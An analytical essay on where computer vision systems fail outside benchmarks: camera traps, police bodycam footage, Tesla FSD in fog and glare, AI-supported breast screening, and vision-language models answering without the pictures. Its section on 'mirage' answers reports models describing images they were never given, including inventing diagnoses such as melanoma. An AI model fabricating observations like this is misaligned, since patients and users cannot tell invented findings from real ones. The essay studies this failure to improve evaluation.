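Ecologists fix motion-triggered cameras to trees and posts. One camera can take thousands of pictures with the same bush in the foreground. If researchers shuffle all the pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, nearly identical pictures end up in both, and a network can recognize the bush and predict the animals that usually walk past it.

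In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a network on new pictures from the wildlife cameras used in training and on pictures from cameras it had never seen, all in the American Southwest. The error rate was more than twice as high at the new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced errors everywhere, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double. Background is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The light, the camera's height and the mix of species also change from site to site.

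*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a starker example. A network trained on more than 3 million camera pictures from 18 American studies was about 97% accurate on pictures from the same studies, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections. The original paper, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (Tabak and colleagues, 2020), also reported accuracies of up to 91% on other collections. An ecologist who knew only the 97% figure could not have predicted which of these results she would get at her own site.

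O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that this is a general problem. An animal can appear at any distance and angle, against any background, so no finite test set can cover everything a camera might record. They conclude that most measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly controlled settings. The premise is hard to dispute, but the camera evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Miller and colleagues found that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy at familiar sites predicted fairly well which network would do better at new ones. However, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite work on flocks of birds in which the models with the best computer vision scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand.

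They suggest that researchers publish their test pictures and state the conditions under which they expect a result to hold. They also suggest linking to a web page where ecologists can run the model on their own labelled pictures before relying on it. The web page is more useful, since ecologists can rarely judge from other people's pictures how different their own are.

### Police body cameras

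Police body cameras record far more video than any department can watch. In *EgoPolice* (2026), Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could find the important moments. They collected 185 hours of public footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's summary, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting, for example, whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone or drew a weapon.

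Accuracy on one-minute clips ranged from 11% for the worst of 12 models to about 77% for the best. The university's headline claim that models miss basic details in one case out of four therefore describes the best models. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues report that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models they tested, had trouble recognising when an officer had a weapon out.

Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the errors to training on clear, well-lit, staged video, whereas body-camera footage is grainy, blurred and fast-moving. Her explanation is plausible, but the low scores could also occur because the footage lacks the detail needed to identify the actions. A better test would compare scores on clear and shaky video of the same actions.

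The study also provides little evidence about the tools police now use. It did not include the specialised commercial products that some departments have bought. The models named in the summary, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Jihoon Chung, one of the researchers, said that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for use, but that depends on how the system is used. Suppose a department has 1,000 hours of video, or 60,000 one-minute clips, and an officer draws a weapon in 60 of them. A system with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 54 of those clips and 2,997 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would show an officer drawing a weapon, so nobody should treat a flag as proof. But a person could check all the flagged clips in 51 hours instead of 1,000, and without the system probably nobody would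 have watched any of them. The six missed clips would matter a great deal if the department assumed that no officer drew a weapon in the unflagged clips.

### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver is supposed to supervise. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

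In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports nine crashes. In those NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

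Those are findings about individual crashes. NHTSA has not established that the vehicles have a defect. It writes of "concerns" about the warning software, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter it sent to Tesla in July, still calls the defect "alleged". Several other points are also open:

- Gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.
- Drivers may not have realised that the cameras were impaired or that they had to step in.
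- Tesla estimates that newer warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.
- Tesla says that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, removes the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

Calculating an accident rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far people drove with FSD in fog or glare. Judging whether that rate is high would also require knowing how often drivers without FSD crash in the same conditions. A full answer from Tesla to the July letter would include monthly mileage with and without FSD but not mileage by weather, so the rate would still be unknown.

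NHTSA asked Tesla for the threshold for a warning, the true and false positives and negatives behind it, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking led to more misses, and why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

The Thai eye system could reject a poor photograph, and the nurse could then take another. A car at speed has only a few seconds to hand control to a driver who may not be watching, so a late warning can leave the driver with almost no time to react.

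### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of success comes from MASAI, a randomised trial that assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University, where the trial was based, says the system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

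The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results together with detection rates from an earlier analysis that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises:

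| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| True positive rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The first row comes from the earlier analysis and the other three from the final one. The true positive rate, calculated from the first two rows, is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

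The trial tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the test. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% fall reported in headlines may be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes.

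The rise in the true positive rate is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused harm, finding them raises the rate without helping anyone. The European panel thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Fewer interval cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer were large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

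The trial measured a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, close to the 45% expected from how the mammograms were assigned. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to a single radiologist, so there were about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

Several features of the procedure probably helped. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so no woman was cleared on the AI system's score alone. The system mainly had to rank mammograms by risk, and ranking tends to carry over from benchmarks to practice better than other parts of a benchmark result. Screening images are also unusually uniform, because trained staff take the same views of every woman. The trial did not vary any of these features, so it can't show how much each contributed. It tested radiologists working with AI, so its results do not support using the system alone.

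Other countries have had similar results. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI came into use, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gain.

Even a good system may need adjusting when it is deployed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored British mammograms. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low partly because the study followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting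 it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold.

### Whether published failures are a fair sample

These cases show how systems can fail, but not how often. Suppose 100 organisations start using a vision system, and it works well for 70 of them. If researchers write up half of the 30 failures and a tenth of the successes, the literature will contain 15 failures and seven successes. A reader would conclude that about two in three deployments fail, when the true figure is three in ten.

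Some of the evidence above went through selection of this kind. NHTSA receives reports of crashes, but not of cars that get through fog safely. The Princeton researchers chose actions that matter for research on policing, including rare and violent ones, so their clips are not a random sample of an officer's day. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray quoted the lowest of several camera results. In the pneumonia study, performance was clearly worse at the outside hospital in only three of five comparisons, although the small number of cases in Indiana may have hidden a drop in the other two. Zech and colleagues also mention an eye-disease system whose AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 at hospitals outside its training data.

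Selection can also make published results look better than typical performance. Companies have little reason to publish disappointing field tests, and hospitals that stop using a product seldom write a paper about it. Many failures are never recorded, such as when a police face-matching camera misses a wanted person. The systems that reach a large randomised trial are probably among the best, since someone has to be confident enough in them to pay for the trial.

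Registration reduces one part of this problem. The MASAI researchers registered their trial and named interval cancers as the main outcome before they had the results, so a bad result would have been hard to hide. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such plan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists three prospective breast screening trials, of which only MASAI assigned women at random. None of the wildlife, police or driving cases here includes a comparable trial.

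## Answering questions about pictures without seeing them

The pneumonia network's shortcut was in the X-rays. A vision-language model also receives a question in words, and the words may be enough to answer it. Testers can find out how often this happens by asking the same questions without the pictures and measuring the model's accuracy, which is called the blind baseline.

### Where the answers come from

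Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, sorted questions that a model had answered correctly without the video they were about. Their examples show several ways to do it:

- The wording gives the answer away. Asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
- General knowledge is enough. A person climbing down a cliff probably relies on a rope for support.
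- The wrong options are weak. If someone is pouring cooking oil into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter or into the wok, it is probably the wok.

A model may also have been trained on the test itself, since most benchmarks are public. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, when given no pictures, did better on two medical benchmarks if the prompt named the benchmark. That suggests the model had learned something about those tests, though perhaps only their style.

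Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that early systems for answering questions about pictures relied more on the question than on the picture. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions that begin with "What sport", a system can do well on them by always answering "tennis". The researchers rebalanced VQA, the standard dataset at the time, by pairing each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so a system that ignores the picture can get at most one of the two right. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in benchmarks for vision-language models and put together MMStar, a set of questions that can't be answered without the picture.

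Such selections age. The makers of VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos, filtered out questions that a leading model could answer blind, but later models can answer many of those that were left. Zhang and colleagues gave several models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks:

| | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
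| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues also compared these blind baselines with full scores for four models. Larger and newer models did better blind, but the points they gained from the video often stayed flat or shrank. They conclude that progress in understanding video has been slower than the scores suggest. That may well be right, but a shrinking gain is weak evidence for it, because a better blind baseline leaves fewer questions that the video can help with. A model that answers 40% of the questions blind and half of the rest with the video gains 30 points, while one that answers 60% blind and half of the rest with the video gains only 20.

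Benchmarks of still pictures have the same weakness. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each, without showing them the pictures. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a widely cited test of expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues discarded the 40.7% of questions that the models usually answered correctly without the pictures, then removed others that were too easy or faulty, which left 7,262. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained, compared with 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

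The discarded questions had inflated the models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Rankings of 27 models on the remaining questions and on the full set had a correlation of 0.98, so the old scores are still useful for choosing between models, as they were with ImageNet's second test set.

### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them to leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any picture. They called an answer a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. On average, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

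Models gave detailed answers about pictures they had not been shown. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical picture, including skin photographs and chest X-rays, 200 times per kind without supplying a picture. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings and refusals combined. The prompts falsely stated that a picture was attached, but an app could do the same if an upload failed, and a patient couldn't tell an invented melanoma from a real finding. The models made this mistake less often in their chat apps than through the interface for programmers, at least when the prompt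 didn't mention an attachment.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on 100,000 of its public training questions with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and did more than 10% better than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

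The comparison was uneven because the small model had been trained on 100,000 solved questions in the same style, and the radiologists probably had not practiced on them. The model's higher score is therefore no evidence about their skill. It does show that the questions contain enough clues for a high score, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a system can read an X-ray. The experiment did not test whether the leading models used the same clues.

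### Correcting the mirage score for chance

To measure how far a benchmark score depends on pictures, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures.

Four models tested on six benchmarks kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the pictures were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

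The mirage score is flawed because it counts lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, guessing is right 25% of the time. A model that scores 50% with pictures and can only guess without them has a mirage score of 25/50, or 0.5, even though nothing in the questions helped it. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 80% with pictures and guesses without them has a mirage score of 0.63. VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks in the study, consists of such questions.

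The correction is simple. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, and let c be the accuracy of guessing. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the share it knows without pictures by the share it knows with them gives

corrected mirage score = (accuracy without pictures − c) / (accuracy with pictures − c).

For the model that can only guess, this is (25 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0, as it should be.

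Asadi and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, has four options per question in this study. MedXpertQA-MM (medical pictures) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five, so c is 20% for both.

| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
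| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

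The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. That is still high for tests of vision, especially for MMMU-Pro, which was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve. But the pictures now account for slightly more than half of the models' corrected scores, and for 65% to 75% in the case of Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three when given the pictures.

The same figures contradict the paper's claim that, on every benchmark, every model scored more without pictures than it gained from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without pictures and gained 39.9 points with them, and the gain was also larger on MicroVQA. Perhaps the figures come from different runs.

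Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture, but luck affects this remedy too. With these three models, the procedure deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, so the procedure would delete more than half of a test even if no model could beat chance without the pictures. The remaining questions are also a skewed sample, because they include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. That is probably why GPT-5.1, even with the pictures, scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is worse than guessing.

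The models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after this cleaning, but both changes depend on gaps of one or two points on about 500 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues' filter is less sensitive to luck because it averages 40 blind answers per question.

### Telling the model to guess

Researchers who measure a blind baseline often tell the model that the picture is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out without saying so. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23, better in five and equally well in two.

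They suggest that the model reasons from the text when it guesses, and that it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if a picture were there. This is possible, but the experiment did not examine the model's internal workings, and an instruction that mentions a missing picture may simply make the model more cautious.

The wording of a prompt makes a large difference to how often models decline to answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open and three closed models on questions that ordinary photographs could not settle. When told to answer, the open models declined only 11.4% of these questions and the closed models 16.3%. When asked whether the questions were answerable, the open models correctly classified 78.0% as unanswerable and the closed models 94.9%. The closed models also rejected nearly a third of the questions that did have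 an answer, so some of the improvement came from general caution. Still, a model that confidently describes a missing picture may be able to detect that it is missing.

Benchmark builders should measure the blind baseline both ways and report the higher figure, because a filter that relies on guessing alone will let through questions that models can answer blind.

### Does the model ignore a picture it has?

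A model that can pass a test without seeing the pictures doesn't necessarily ignore them when it has them. A doctor may guess the diagnosis from a patient's history and still look at the X-ray. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without pictures and 80 with them, it may use every picture, or it may use them only when the text is not enough. To find out which, testers have to change the picture and see whether the answer changes.

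*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models with and without pictures. One of its benchmarks was POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Accuracy was 94% to 98% with the pictures and 50% to 57% without them, so these models clearly used the pictures.

They did not always use the part that mattered. The researchers took pictures that contained the object in question, such as a baseball glove, and blacked out either the exact shape of the object or a whole box around it. In another test, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered yes:

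| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The second column of figures is less damning than it looks, because a black patch in the shape of a glove is decent evidence of a glove. A black box hides the outline, but a player with one hand hidden may well be wearing a glove. The last column is the fairest test because the right answer is always no. A yes there is probably based on the baseball field and the player, though a few imperfect edits may have contributed. Relying on the surroundings is the same kind of shortcut as recognising a cow by the grass, and it requires looking at the picture.

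Lan and colleagues also found that covering 75% of the picture in black left accuracy on POPE at 76% to 81%. They take this as a sign that the benchmark does not test fine detail. The criticism is fair, but a large object may still be partly visible in the remaining quarter, and a person might do fairly well too.

Another approach is to look for traces of blind answering inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected when the picture was missing. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict an answer's label from the model's internal values while the picture was present.

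On VQA-RAD, simple probes of the residual stream in two models were right 72% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 59% and 62%, so the probes had detected something beyond the wording. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the picture were right 96% to 97% of the time, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the same two runs.

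The labels are also a weak measure of whether a model ignored the picture. A doctor who expects pneumonia and then finds it on the X-ray also gives the same answer before and after looking.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that models producing mirage-like answers sometimes rely on the text alone and sometimes form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. To measure how much the text helps, they took the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer after reading the question, and subtracted the logarithm of that probability when the prompt is only "What is the answer?". For one small model, this index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3 (if the logarithms are natural ones). On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely there, yet mirage-like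 answers were common.

If the suspicion is right, removing clues from the questions would fix only the first kind of failure. The researchers call the suspicion a hypothesis because they found correlations but did not test the effect of changing the internal values.

### Dogs with five legs

A model can also recognise what a picture shows and then answer from memory. Ordinary pictures don't reveal this, because the remembered answer is also correct. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by altering pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to 91 kinds of animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, got every question about the unaltered pictures right, but counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. Across all seven kinds of altered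 picture in the study, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features from the models' vision components, and it judged the leg counts with 95% accuracy. Information about the extra leg was therefore available at an early stage, but something later in the model failed to use it.

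Newer models do better, but their results vary widely. Seed, the research team of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, lists scores on this benchmark of 77.4% for its Seed2.0 Pro and 28% for GPT-5.2, though the scoring may differ from that of the original study. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of pictures with altered counts and gave the usual count for 84.5%.

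The most careful comparison with people is in *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026). The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most counts were small, so that wrong answers would rarely come from losing count. People saw each picture for a few seconds, and the researchers used the majority answer from 25 people.

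| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, an open model | not given here | 64.6% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. They gave the usual count about two thirds of the time when a part had been removed, such as one of a horse's four legs, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when something had been added.

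Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely less on memory. Writing "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures were altered. The main results are with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points, but the strongest current models were not in the study and may gain more.

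Relying on memory can be reasonable. Suppose one in 100,000 photographs of dogs shows a dog with five legs, and a model miscounts four legs as five in 1% of photographs. In 100,000 photographs, it will count five legs about 1,000 times by mistake and once correctly, so when it counts five, it should nearly always trust its memory that dogs have four. A model that did this would score close to zero on a test made up of five-legged dogs. As with cows and grass, a model whose vision was as reliable as a person's could trust what it sees.

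Answering from expectation instead of from the picture matters most when someone is checking the picture for an exception, such as a missing screw or an unusual scan. *Seeing What Is Actually There* suggests that performance in such cases depends strongly on the subject. GPT-5 was right 85.1% of the time on altered industrial pictures but 31.5% of the time on altered medical ones, where it gave the normally expected answer in 66.3% of cases.

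## Comparing machine vision with human vision

People almost never miss an extra leg on an animal, but leading models often do. A mistake that no person would make may come from missing knowledge rather than poor vision. Monkeys can plainly see, yet they also fail some tests that people find easy. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys can apply many rules for sorting pictures, such as living against lifeless things, but fail on rules that depend on human culture. Their behaviour was closer to that of networks trained on pictures alone than to that of people.

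### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Psychologists who study infants depend on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on something. Apparently they expect things to fall, and they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

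A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This failure makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

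### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone derives three conditions from experiments with pictures, though he does not expect every study to meet all of them.

Testers can build the limits of human vision into the machine. Many adversarial perturbations fool only machines because they are too small for the human eye to detect. In an experiment Firestone describes, researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks and then computed image changes that still made the networks label a cat as a dog. These changes added visible dog-like features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog".

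Testers can also place people under the same constraints as the machine. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of 1,000 labels, even for a meaningless pattern. Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns that networks had confidently labelled, for example as a crossword puzzle, and let them choose only from a few ImageNet labels. People picked the network's label more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) criticised the statistics, but their re-analysis also found above-chance agreement.

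Limiting how long people can look at a picture makes sense when comparing them with older networks, which process a picture in a single pass. The studies behind SNAP and LAION-C both set such a limit. It makes less sense when comparing people with a vision-language model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

Finally, testers can fit the task to each participant, whether a person or a network. People recognise small cut-outs of a photograph almost perfectly down to a critical size and hardly at all below it, while networks' accuracy on the same cut-outs declined gradually. This looked like a basic difference, but the cut-outs had been selected in experiments with people. When other researchers used the networks to select the cut-outs, the networks' accuracy dropped just as abruptly. The abrupt drop therefore does not distinguish people from networks, but the two still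 needed different cut-outs, so they rely on different features.

These conditions don't excuse every failure. Firestone's counterexample is a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. None did much better than guessing. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels can explain that, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. Networks of that design probably lacked the ability, but the result doesn't carry over to models built differently.

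### Illusions fool people who can see

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. Most people see the line with the inward-pointing heads as longer, while a program that counts pixels finds that the lines are equal. People can see despite making this error, so one such failure is not enough to show that a machine cannot see.

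Firestone's conditions help to interpret the result. A person with a ruler is on a par with the program and will say that the lines are equal. The question "Which line is longer?" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to how long the lines look or how long they are. Firestone reports that networks fall for some illusions but not others, and mentions that they may "misunderstand" which feature to report, as people sometimes do.

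Vision-language models could give the right answer from memory, because their training data probably includes the fact that the lines in this illusion are equal in length. A tester could check for this by keeping the arrowheads and making one line a tenth longer, much as researchers added a leg to images of familiar animals.

If a network made the same errors on visual illusions as people, that would suggest it processes images somewhat as people do. However, an engineer measuring cracks in a bridge would prefer a network that does not make those errors.

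### The case against human-like networks

Firestone warns against concluding too much from machines' failures, and Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, give the same warning about machines' successes. Many researchers call neural networks the best available models of human vision because the networks label photographs more accurately than other models, and best predict both the mistakes people make and brain activity in people and monkeys looking at pictures.

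Bowers and colleagues object that these predictions are averages over pictures that differ in many ways at once. Suppose some brain cells respond to the round shape of an orange, while a network responds to its colour. On ordinary photographs of fruit, the network will predict the cells' activity well, because round shapes and orange colour usually occur together. A picture of a blue orange would reveal the difference. The cow on the grass is an example of the same problem, except that the network there predicts a label instead of brain activity.

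Some researchers want controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. Brain-Score, a ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain, uses at least one such experiment, which compared photographs with line drawings. But it averages the results over all conditions, so the score doesn't show the effect of removing colour and texture.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that seemed to classify pictures as people do until researchers swapped the upper and lower parts. The network kept giving the same answers after the swap, although people changed theirs. The article also quotes critics who blame peer review for rewarding studies that find similarities between networks and people.

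Recent experiments support the complaint about averages. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models appeared to predict brain activity equally well. Differences emerged when researchers used the models to create pictures designed to control neurons' firing precisely, and showed these pictures to monkeys.

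Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for disagreements between people and four networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of the networks classified differently. For a given picture, one network might assign high confidence to "lion" and the other to "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit. Each network matched an individual's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice among the other viewers matched it at least 85.0% of the time.

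The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with whichever label a person chose. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Another 17 similar networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The labels and viewing time were fair by Firestone's standards. However, the study searched only for pictures that divide networks, and a similar search for pictures that divide people might have made people look less consistent.

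### The replies

The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with replies from other researchers, several of whom accepted much of the criticism. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) argue that networks have become worse models of human vision as their accuracy has grown. They recommend better training data and learning algorithms. Slagter (2023) thinks the approach itself has to change, because people explore what is in front of them, guided by what they already know, rather than passively receiving pictures.

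Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend. In their view, networks have already helped researchers map human cognition broadly without neglecting individual psychological findings.

Some later results suggest that training causes part of the difference. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of infants' sight during training, and their networks relied much more on shape. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes simple networks that can join separate fragments into an outline, an ability often thought to require feedback loops. These experiments show what networks can learn, but the networks people use may not have learned it.

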